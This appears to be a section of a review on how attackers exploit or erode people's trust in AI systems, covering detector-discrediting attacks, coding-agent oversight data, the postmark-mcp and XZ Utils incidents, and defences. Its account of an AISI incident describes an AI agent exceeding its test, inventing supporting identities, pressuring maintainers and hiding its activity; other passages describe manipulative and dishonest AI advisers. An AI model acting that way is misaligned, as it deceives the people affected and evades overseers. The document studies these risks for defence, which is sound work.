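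Rusert tested the attack on news items and film reviews. It lowered the accuracy of three detectors by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points on average, while the classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points. Short texts were the most vulnerable, partly because one added word changes them more.

Three people then looked at both models' outputs for each of 120 texts and judged whether an attack was under way. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87 percent of untouched texts, 67 percent of texts altered by an ordinary attack, and 41 percent of texts altered by RedHerring. Rusert takes the last figure as evidence of distrust. People did often overrule the detector, but Rusert didn't measure whether they paid less attention to its later warnings, which is the attacker's ultimate goal.

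In one sense the detector was right, because an attacker had altered these posts. Rusert counts the flags as false because the classifier's label was still correct. A moderator would probably see them the same way, so the attack can discredit a detector that correctly identifies altered posts.

One of Rusert's own tests shows that false alarms can help a real attacker even when a company responds sensibly and keeps its detector. To counter the false alarms, he used the classifier's confidence to decide whether to believe a flag, since ordinary attacks tend to lower that confidence and RedHerring doesn't. For one detector on news texts, this raised accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9 to 82.6 percent. But the share of ordinary attacks it caught fell from 96.8 to 88.9 percent, so more than three times as many attacks that had fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

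### Distrust of the warning, trust in the payment

The same two-step plan could work on the clerk. Suppose the assistant also gives ten warnings a month about suspicious invoices, and half of them are about real fraud. A fraudster sends in harmless but odd-looking invoices that set off 90 more. Now only one warning in 20 is about real fraud, and the clerk starts to dismiss them. When the fraudulent invoice arrives, the clerk ignores the warning and approves the payment. Underreliance on the warnings has let a harmful payment through, just as overreliance would.

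The clerk would be wrong to dismiss the warnings, even if only one in 20 is right. If the invoices are for $10,000 each, ignoring a warning means an expected loss of $500, while checking it costs $5. An attacker who relies on distrust needs the clerk to overreact to the false alarms and dismiss the warnings.

But the plan can also succeed without any loss of trust. A clerk with time for only 20 checks a month could look into every warning before the flood. Afterwards, the clerk would miss four frauds in five on average, even while taking every warning seriously. *RADAMS* (2021) models this kind of attack on industrial control systems, with feints that exhaust the operators' attention. In one example, repeated login attempts set off so many alerts that operators fail to respond in time to a sensor's temperature warning. The attacker may not be able to tell whether a warning went unanswered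 because of distrust or overload, and has little reason to care. The difference matters to the firm, because extra staff would help an overloaded clerk but might do nothing for one who no longer believes the warnings.

### Which errors suit which attack

An attacker who wants to exploit trust and one who wants to destroy it need nearly opposite errors.

| | Exploiting trust | Destroying trust |
|---|---|---|
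| Error | One the user can't see | One the user sees at once |
| Task | Hard or unfamiliar, with a high stake | Easy and familiar, with any stake |
| Timing | After reliance has grown | Early, while many tasks remain |
| Quick feedback | Exposes the attack | Spreads the damage |
| Harm | A few bad decisions | Extra mistakes on all later tasks |

The evidence is strongest for the choice of task. Besides the bird experiment, the explanation study by Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers less on easy questions than on hard ones, and players in the quiz quickly lowered their opinion of the AI when it missed an easy question. But no experiment has run both kinds of attack on comparable groups, so it's unclear how much an attacker gains by choosing the right kind of error.

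An early attack can do more harm, mostly because it leaves users without the system for longer. If an attack in January makes the firm drop its assistant, the firm makes 75 extra mistakes by the end of the year, compared with about six if the attack comes in December. Early errors may also reduce trust for longer, since the insect experts who saw the classifier fail first mostly kept their low opinion of it. But trust in the housing assistant recovered after a bad first session, and an early attack achieves little if users soon return to the system.

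The two attackers also differ in how aggressive they should be. The self-limiting loop described by Fan and colleagues makes the invoice fraudster hold back, but an attacker who wants the firm to abandon the assistant has a reason to be more aggressive, up to the point where the failures start to look like sabotage. A firm that suspects sabotage may look for the culprit and keep the assistant, so the most effective errors probably look like incompetence. This attacker also has to tamper with the tasks that people find easiest to check, so Lu and colleagues suggest that defenders guard those tasks most closely or plant decoys among them.

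## Records and incidents from systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, people used a system for an hour or less and risked only points or small amounts of money. Records from everyday work cover months, and security incidents involve real attackers and victims, but researchers don't control when a system fails or who is using it. The records can show whether people supervise an AI system differently as they gain experience, and the incidents can show whether attackers exploit people's trust in these systems.

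Most of the usage data comes from coding agents, which can write software, run commands and change files. A developer can supervise an agent by approving each action before it happens, reviewing the finished code, or both. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers have studied these two habits separately, and little is known about whether developers who give an agent more freedom take more or less care over the actions they do approve.

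### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before it acted unless users switched to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent.

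Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and are not necessarily giving up oversight.

The interruptions show that someone is paying attention, but not that they would catch an attack. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The common reasons listed don't include stopping a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done that. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could also explain the increase, because they need more human input.

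The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Everyone also began with manual approval, so a user who changed the setting for any reason added to the rise.

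Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people click through without reading. It was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to present human approval as weak.

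A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. A hypothetical user who rejects every faulty action they check and approves everything else would still have a high approval rate if few actions were faulty.

| User | Faulty actions per 100 | Share checked | Approved | Faulty actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 100% | 90 | 0 |
| Experienced, with a better agent | 4 | 100% | 96 | 0 |
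| Experienced, checking less | 10 | 40% | 96 | 6 |

The two experienced users have the same approval rate, but only one of them lets faulty actions through. A user who learns which tasks the agent does well and gives it only those would look like the careful user in the middle row. A researcher would have to know how many of the approved actions were faulty to tell the two experienced users apart.

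Some evidence suggests that the agents improved. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users also seem to be selective, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. But a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the difference between these rates does not measure how well people spot danger.

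People may also stop checking an agent's actions without trusting it more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead without approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. According to the study, some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. An attacker could exploit the lack of supervision without having earned these users' trust. Because the study covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval causes no problems.

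### Reviewing an agent's code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed AI agents' finished code. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) over about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8 percent in the later part. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, and 28 percent approved less often.

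The paper also reports a larger increase, from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, between the tenth of reviews written with the least reviewing experience and the tenth written with the most. This increase may partly reflect a change in who was reviewing, since only 52 of the 400 people wrote 50 or more reviews. The smaller increase is better evidence of a change in behaviour because it comes from comparing the same people with themselves.

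In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. However, all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and better code from them would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues say they can't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality.

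Yu and colleagues argue that scrutiny declined, mainly on the evidence that reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenths, and reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. The team sees this as a sign of habit, because a reviewer who had come to trust the code with good reason would still inspect it just as closely.

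But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to complain about. Suppose approving reviews contained no such comments, while the others always averaged 1.40. The rise in approval would then lower the overall average from

0.721 × 1.40 = 1.01 to 0.576 × 1.40 = 0.81

with no change in how closely anyone read the code. That is almost the whole decline. Some approvals do come with comments, so the true effect is probably smaller, but the published averages can't separate it from carelessness. The time between the opening of a pull request and its review gives no clear answer either. The median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most of which was presumably waiting.

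Other data suggests that people oversee agents' code only a little less than human code, at least by the crude measure of whether a human reviewed it at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects accepted an average of 34.5 percent of agent-written pull requests with no human review, compared with 30.5 percent of human-written ones. It also raises the question of who counts as a reviewer. If an agent is only a tool, then a developer who checks the code it wrote for them is reviewing their own work, and the code has had no independent review.

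*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that only 8 percent of reviewed agent-written pull requests had only human reviewers, compared with 25 percent of human-written ones. When pull requests reviewed by both people and AI systems are included, the shares rise to 42 and 47 percent. The paper also warns that maintainers, the people who run a project, may inspect code without leaving a comment. An employer would have the same difficulty checking the work of a clerk who approves payments, because a log of approved payments doesn't show whether the clerk opened the supplier file first.

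### An email tool that changed after two days

In September 2025, a tool for AI assistants began secretly copying its users' emails. The tool, postmark-mcp, let an assistant send messages through the email service Postmark. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside software. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that 15 versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 began sending a copy of every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the same version.

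Users of postmark-mcp had very little time to form an opinion of the tool by using it before the harmful version came out. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first release to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful version to 17 September, so all the clean versions came out within about two days. This makes the case a less clear example of build-then-exploit than it first appears. Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, says that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", and Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious.

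Most of the trust in the package seems to have come from its association with Postmark and from its developer's existing reputation. The package had the same name as Postmark's official project and reused its code. Its developer used what Koi took to be his real name and had 31 other packages on npm, the public registry where he published it. Borrowing Postmark's name suggests that he meant to mislead people about where the tool came from, but not that he had planned the theft from the first version. Koi speculates that he may have run into money trouble or received an offer. He did not answer Koi's questions.

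The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of those were in active use. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Some of those were probably repeat or automated downloads, and some must have been of the clean versions. The stolen emails could have included invoices and password resets, but none of these accounts shows what the thief did with them.

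Koi's automated scanner flagged the package because its behaviour had changed. Koi contacted the developer, who then deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail until users removed them.

Complacency probably had little to do with the theft. A user who read every email before the assistant sent it would have seen nothing wrong, because the tool added the hidden recipient afterwards. Reading the new version's code would have revealed the change, but a new user had no more reason to do that than a long-time user.

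Many attacks on AI agents can succeed before the attacker has done anything to earn trust. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious "skills", add-ons that teach an agent to do a particular task, collected from a public repository. In 86 percent of them, the user or agent had to install a fake prerequisite before the skill would do its apparently harmless job, so the attack could succeed during setup. Two accounts published 81 percent of the skills, so the 86 percent figure reflects the choices of very few people. It also leaves out skills whose attackers were still waiting to act, because nobody would have classed them as malicious yet.

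### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

The best-documented case of patiently built trust involves a contributor who appeared to be human. XZ Utils is a set of data compression programs that most versions of the Linux operating system include. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began submitting small improvements. During 2022, other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer maintainer to share control. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly and publish new releases.

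After several ordinary releases, Jia Tan published two versions in February and March 2024 with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on some of the servers that installed them. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and publicly announced the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after the first harmful release. By then it had reached test versions and other frequently updated editions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

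More than two years passed between Jia Tan's first contribution to XZ Utils and the backdoor. A stranger could not have published an official release in 2021. The maintainer gave Jia Tan that power after a long run of useful contributions, which almost certainly influenced the decision, although pressure from the other accounts may also have influenced it.

Trust helped the attacker here mainly by giving them more authority. The attacker's good record raised the stake in the earlier formula for expected harm, whether or not it also made anyone check less. But the maintainer trusted a colleague, not an AI system, so the case doesn't show whether people extend authority to software in the same way.

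### An AI agent with invented supporters

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into another open-source project, this time in days. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the attempt. AISI had given agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test that targeted real people or organisations. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, took most of these actions.

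An AI agent looked into a project's maintainers, proposed a malicious change and created several fake identities to press for its approval. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human maintainer refused the code.

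The agent relied on pressure, with little sign that it had built trust over time. The episode lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI doesn't describe any useful contributions before the malicious one. The agent invented supporters to try to make up for its lack of a record, much as the suspected fake accounts had supported Jia Tan. But Jia Tan also had months of real work to point to by then.

The incident shows that an AI system can choose this kind of social manipulation to complete a task. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. AISI is still unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

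The maintainer's refusal is also only one case. It suggests that a careful reviewer can resist a few days of pressure from strangers, but a maintainer who had accepted a year of good work from the same account might have looked less closely. An agent could produce that year of work far more easily than a person could. AISI found that one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents discovered and used, so an agent might be able to exploit a good record that another agent built.

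### What the incidents leave open

| Case | Good behaviour before the harm | What people trusted | Reach | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 15 versions in about two days | A tool with a known company's name | 1,643 downloads, clean versions included | Automated scan |
| XZ Utils | Over two years of contributions, several releases | An apparently human contributor | Test and fast-moving versions of Linux | Engineer investigating slow logins |
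| AISI's agent | None described | Invented contributors | None, as the maintainer refused the code | Maintainer's review, and separately AISI's security monitoring |

None of these is a confirmed case of an adversary shaping people's trust in an AI adviser over time. The email tool comes closest, because AI assistants used it, but its users had no reason to change their opinion of the assistant's advice. The XZ Utils attack involved a long build-up of trust but no AI, and AISI's AI agent acted without such a build-up.

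These cases show that people attempt such schemes and that the harm can be serious, but not how often the schemes work. Suppose 20 developers publish clean tools, planning to make them harmful later. The public would learn of one incident if 19 gave up for lack of users and researchers caught the other, but also if all 20 succeeded and researchers caught only one. The XZ Utils backdoor could easily have gone unnoticed, since it was discovered only because an engineer investigated a half-second delay.

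A single incident also cannot show whether the good behaviour caused the harm. There is a strong case that it did for XZ Utils, because the contributor needed authority to publish releases. For postmark-mcp, the answer depends on how many victims updated from a clean version and how many installed the harmful version first. The first group had at least some experience of a tool that worked. The second would have lost their emails even if the developer had never published a clean version. The download total doesn't separate the two groups, but npm's download records for each version, together with victims' installation logs, might.

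## Defences and how far they have been tested

A defence can work before an error gets through, by keeping users' trust calibrated or getting them to keep checking the system's output. It can also work afterwards, by limiting the loss or exposing the attacker. In most of the experiments on people, the system made mistakes but nobody was trying to mislead the participants. In the one experiment below with a manipulative assistant, the assistant followed a script, so it couldn't adapt to the defence.

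| Defence | Purpose | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | Calibrate trust | Experiments without an attacker |
| Making users think before they accept advice | Calibrate trust | Mostly experiments without an attacker |
| Warnings during a conversation | Calibrate trust | Experiment with a scripted manipulative assistant |
| Training with failures | Keep up checking | Experiment without an attacker |
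| Planted errors | Keep up checking | Practice in baggage screening and laboratory search tasks |
| Random audits and checks based on the stake | Keep up checking | Calculation |
| Limits, delays, reviews and second sources | Limit the loss | Mostly ordinary practice and calculation |
| Language models as detectors | Expose the attacker | Recordings of teams under attack |
| Decoy tasks and randomised cross-checks | Expose or confuse the attacker | Proposals |

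### Keeping trust calibrated

An assistant that says when it is unsure gives users a reason to check its answers more closely. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how the uncertainty is phrased.

Stating the system's confidence helps with unintentional errors, but an attacker who controls the output can also control the stated confidence. For example, the hidden text in the fraudster's invoice makes the assistant treat the false account as verified. A confidence score is useful against an attack only if it comes from a part of the system that the attacker can't reach.

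Another defence, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on a task in which people had to replace the ingredient that added the most carbohydrates to a meal. In these versions, participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence, or worked without AI. The analysis covers 199 people, and the simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

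| Assistance | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing made people significantly less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Showing the AI's confidence did no better than showing the explanation alone.

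Forcing also hardly changed the overall score, which suggests that people did worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that, on the questions the AI got right, people were correct about 72 percent of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67 percent with forcing. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar trade-off. In one of their experiments, people first decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and saw the AI's advice only if it differed from their answer. They followed both correct and incorrect advice less often than people who saw it from the start, and the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly.

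Forcing people to think about each decision becomes less worthwhile as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose forcing reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points, as in the meal experiment, and all mistakes are equally harmful. The AI in the face experiments was right 92.5 percent of the time, so 1,000 decisions would include 75 wrong suggestions, and forcing would prevent 12 mistakes. But it would cause more than 12 if people also rejected 1.3 percentage points more of the 925 correct suggestions. With a payment assistant that is wrong once in 200 payments, forcing would do more harm than good if people rejected even 0.1 percentage points more of the correct suggestions. Forcing the clerk to think about every payment therefore makes little sense, but it may be worthwhile for the few payments on which a mistake would be very expensive.

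Attempts to repeat the benefit have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations (cited in *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). A 2022 blog post, *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, urged some caution about claims that such a small nudge has a big effect.

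Users may also reject forcing designs. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca said that participants disliked the interventions, and another commentator expected consumers to abandon systems that demand so much thought. In the published ratings, however, people were only slightly less willing to use the forcing designs often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference was not significant. They did find the designs significantly more complex.

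### Warnings under attack and warnings that people ignore

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested defences against an assistant designed to manipulate people. Their 150 participants used it to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The assistant was scripted to use tactics such as flattering them, favouring certain brands and adding content they hadn't asked for. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation, and an animated dog warned them whenever the program detected one of these tactics.

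People who saw these warnings followed 53.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent for people without any defence (p = 0.004). A briefing before the conversation had no significant effect. Warnings that also required a written response had no significant effect either, with people following 63.0 percent of the recommendations, but the experiment was too small to show that the writing made the warnings less effective.

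The warnings seem to have worked without making people better at recognising manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and self-reported awareness of manipulation afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. A firm could therefore underestimate a warning's effect if it only asked staff whether they had noticed anything suspicious. But two tasks are too few to show whether the warnings would still work after months of using the assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people stopped responding to repeated warnings, and varying their appearance only slowed the decline.

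Some warnings have little effect from the start. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps two scores between 0 and 1, a machine score for how trustworthy the system is and a human score for how much the user trusts it. The machine score is based on evidence that a hidden observer enters about the chatbot's responses. The human score depends on whether the user accepts each response and on four ratings. If the human score exceeds the machine score by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the chatbot tells the user to verify the output carefully.

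Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps, while observers secretly introduced flaws. In 16 of 25 cases, the human score did not change after a flaw, although participants could see the machine score on the screen. When the warning appeared automatically because trust was too high, the human score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Ding and colleagues did not design the study to establish causes, and with so few participants and no comparison group, it is weak evidence about warnings in general.

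The chatbot also has a flaw that would matter more during an attack. Its machine score starts at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark, and falls only if an observer reports a problem. Every session therefore began with the user classed as too distrustful, and the chatbot's standard message to such users is that the system performs well and they can rely on it. If nobody noticed the altered account number, the chatbot would tell a suspicious clerk to trust the assistant more.

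### Keeping up the checks

People may check a system more after seeing it fail than after being told it could. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice, though the training did not eliminate complacency. This is useful evidence because the experiment measured checking directly. However, it did not include an attacker, and a clerk who has practised on misread amounts may still not think to check account numbers.

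Training can wear off, so some organisations test people on the job. In airport baggage screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then displays a message saying that the weapon was fictional. This is done partly because people often miss things they rarely see. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. The experiment did not measure how many real weapons the planted images help screeners find.

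Planting errors in an AI system's output is sometimes called a reliance drill, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a paper on such drills. Suppose a firm makes 5,000 payments a year, of which five are fraudulent. If it plants another 50 false account numbers in the AI system's output and its clerk catches 30, the clerk's detection rate is about 60 percent, give or take 14 points. The firm can't calculate this rate from real frauds because it doesn't know about the ones the clerk missed.

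The firm has to stop planted payments before any money leaves and promptly tell the clerk that they were tests. Otherwise, the firm may destroy trust in a good assistant as effectively as a saboteur would. The tests also have to come from someone other than the assistant's operator, because a dishonest operator who knows which payments are tests can make the assistant behave well on those.

Random audits need no planted errors but are poor protection against a single large theft. If the firm audits one payment in ten, it has a 65 percent chance of catching at least one of ten frauds, but only a 10 percent chance of catching a fraudster who waits for a large invoice and steals once.

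### Why checks should follow the stake

Checks meant to stop a fraudster who is waiting for a larger payment should depend on how much the firm could lose. Many people would check a new assistant closely and then ease off as its record improves, which is reasonable for catching honest mistakes but not for stopping that kind of fraud.

Suppose the year's 5,000 payments consist of 4,900 at $500 and 100 at $10,000, and each check costs $5 and always reveals a false account number. The firm could follow one of three rules:

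- After a good record, check a random 10 percent of all payments.
- Check every payment of $10,000 or more and 400 of the others at random.
- Check each payment with a probability that rises with its size.

For the last rule, the firm first decides how large an expected loss it will accept from one attack, say $500. It then checks a payment of s dollars with probability

1 − 500/s

and never checks payments of $500 or less. A $1,000 payment has a 50 percent chance of a check and a $10,000 payment a 95 percent chance.

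| Rule | Checks per year | Expected loss from a false $500 payment | From a false $5,000 payment | From a false $10,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of everything | 500 | $450 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| All large payments, some others | 500 | $459 | $4,592 | $0 |
| Probability rises with the stake | 95 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Checking all large payments protects them completely, but a fraudster who learns the rule will send an invoice just below the limit. Under the last rule, a fraudster who knows the formula still gains nothing by choosing a different amount above $500. This rule also requires 95 checks a year instead of 500, so the objection that checks take too long is much weaker.

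However, the fraudster could send twenty $500 invoices, none of which the firm would check. Auditing one in twenty small payments as well would raise the total to 340 checks and give the firm a 64 percent chance of catching at least one of those invoices.

Software should choose which payments to check, because a clerk making that choice will probably check fewer as their trust in the AI grows. But no rule for choosing payments helps if the attacker has also changed the supplier file.

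### Limiting the loss

A firm can also limit its losses from errors that get past the clerk. If the assistant can't pay more than $1,000 without a second person's approval, the firm can't lose more than that on one payment through the clerk's trust alone. The limit has to cover the total paid to a supplier over some period, or the fraudster can split a large bill into small ones. Unlike the limit in the influence limiter for recommender systems, this one doesn't rise as the assistant builds up a good record.

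The second approval adds little unless the second person really checks. Suppose each of two people would miss 40 percent of false account numbers. If they check independently, 16 percent get past both, but if the second person signs whatever the first has approved, 40 percent still do.

Making payments reversible helps only if someone discovers the error in time. A three-day delay is too short if the real supplier doesn't complain for a month. The firm could instead write to the address it already has for the supplier as soon as an invoice gives a new account number, and hold the payment until it gets an answer.

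Tools need a new review when they change, as the postmark-mcp case shows. A firm can keep using the version it reviewed until someone has examined the update, but this also delays security fixes.

Users can also check an AI's answers against independent sources. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, but that research had no attacker. In Fan and colleagues' explanation experiment, citations were among the features that made wrong answers persuasive. Fan and colleagues therefore propose that a separate system verify each citation and number in an explanation, label it as verified or not, and block explanations with unsupported claims. They also suggest fixed templates that leave less room for persuasive language, and stronger warnings on subjects where people are most vulnerable. They tested none of these defences.

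A second AI is an independent source only if it doesn't share the first one's information. Two assistants that each miss 10 percent of false accounts would together miss 1 percent if their errors were independent, but if both rely on the same corrupted supplier file, they will make the same mistake. Their agreement could then make the clerk more confident in a false account. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats pressure to conform as a possible drawback of advice from several AIs. Calling the supplier on a number from an old contract is slower but doesn't depend on the invoice or the assistant.

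### Detecting a dishonest adviser

Language models might be able to spot a dishonest adviser from its behaviour. Musaffar and colleagues tested this on recordings of their quiz experiment. The models received the players' chat, everyone's answers and how players divided their points, but not the questions. Half of the longer samples came from the honest phase and half from the attack, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

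| Rounds in each sample | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82% correct |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81% correct |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51% correct |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 mini | 50% correct |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 83% correct |
| 1 | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | Caught every attack, with false alarms in 17.8% of other rounds |

Without fine-tuning, every model labelled all the single-round samples as harmless. Musaffar and colleagues call this a benign bias and suggest that it resembles language models' tendency to be too agreeable with people.

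The results are less impressive than they look, because the detectors were apparently given the right answers. The paper states in one place that these were withheld, but the published instructions list the correct option among the data for each round. A detector with that information could flag every wrong answer as a lie. It would catch every lie, and would raise a false alarm only when the AI made an honest mistake. In the single-round test, the AI made about 55 such mistakes across 22 teams in roughly 320 rounds without an attack, so the false alarm rate would be about 17 percent. The fine-tuned model's results are almost the same as this rule would produce, so it may have learned little else.

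Counting errors might even identify the attack better than the language models do on longer samples. The AI was wrong in about 25 percent of honest rounds and 69 percent of rounds in the attack phase. If those rates were constant, a rule that flagged any AI with at least five errors in ten rounds would be right about 93 percent of the time. The AI gave more false answers towards the end, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, the calculation casts doubt on the abstract's claim that simple heuristics do not easily identify the attack.

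The clerk's firm couldn't use either method in the same way, because nobody tells it which account numbers are correct. Even if a detector worked equally well on payments, a false-alarm rate of 17.8 percent would produce about 890 false alarms a year, compared with five real frauds, and the clerk would soon have good reason to ignore it. Musaffar and colleagues reduce false alarms by waiting until several rounds look suspicious, and their accuracy peaks at about 78 percent when they require three. But requiring three would miss a fraudster who needs only one false payment.

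The researchers did not test the detector in live teams or against an attacker who knew about it, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might learn to look cooperative. They recommend using it alongside other defences, for example to prompt a person to investigate.

### Decoys and unpredictable checks

Lu and colleagues propose planting decoys among easy tasks, which could expose an attacker without anyone having to judge real payments. The firm might create a fictitious supplier whose correct account number it knows, and raise an alarm if the assistant tries to pay a different account. If one easy task in 20 is a decoy, a saboteur who corrupts 20 easy tasks at random has a 64 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy. Decoys would do little against the invoice fraudster, who tampers only with an invoice of his own.

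An attacker can also study when people rely on a system. Fan and colleagues suggest in their 2025 position paper that a self-driving car could compare its map with its camera images at random times, so that an attacker who altered a road sign would find it harder to predict when the driver would trust the car's reading of it. The proposal is plausible but untested, and the checks would have to be frequent. If the car compares the two sources only one time in ten, the attacker still avoids a check nine times in ten, even without being able to predict them.

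Defences can also cause the underreliance that some attackers want. Fan and colleagues warn that overly defensive interfaces could make people needlessly sceptical. If the firm shuts down its assistant whenever a decoy fails, a saboteur can corrupt one decoy and force the clerk to type payments by hand, which led to 75 extra mistakes a year in the earlier example. Checking more payments while someone investigates would protect the firm and keep the assistant in use.
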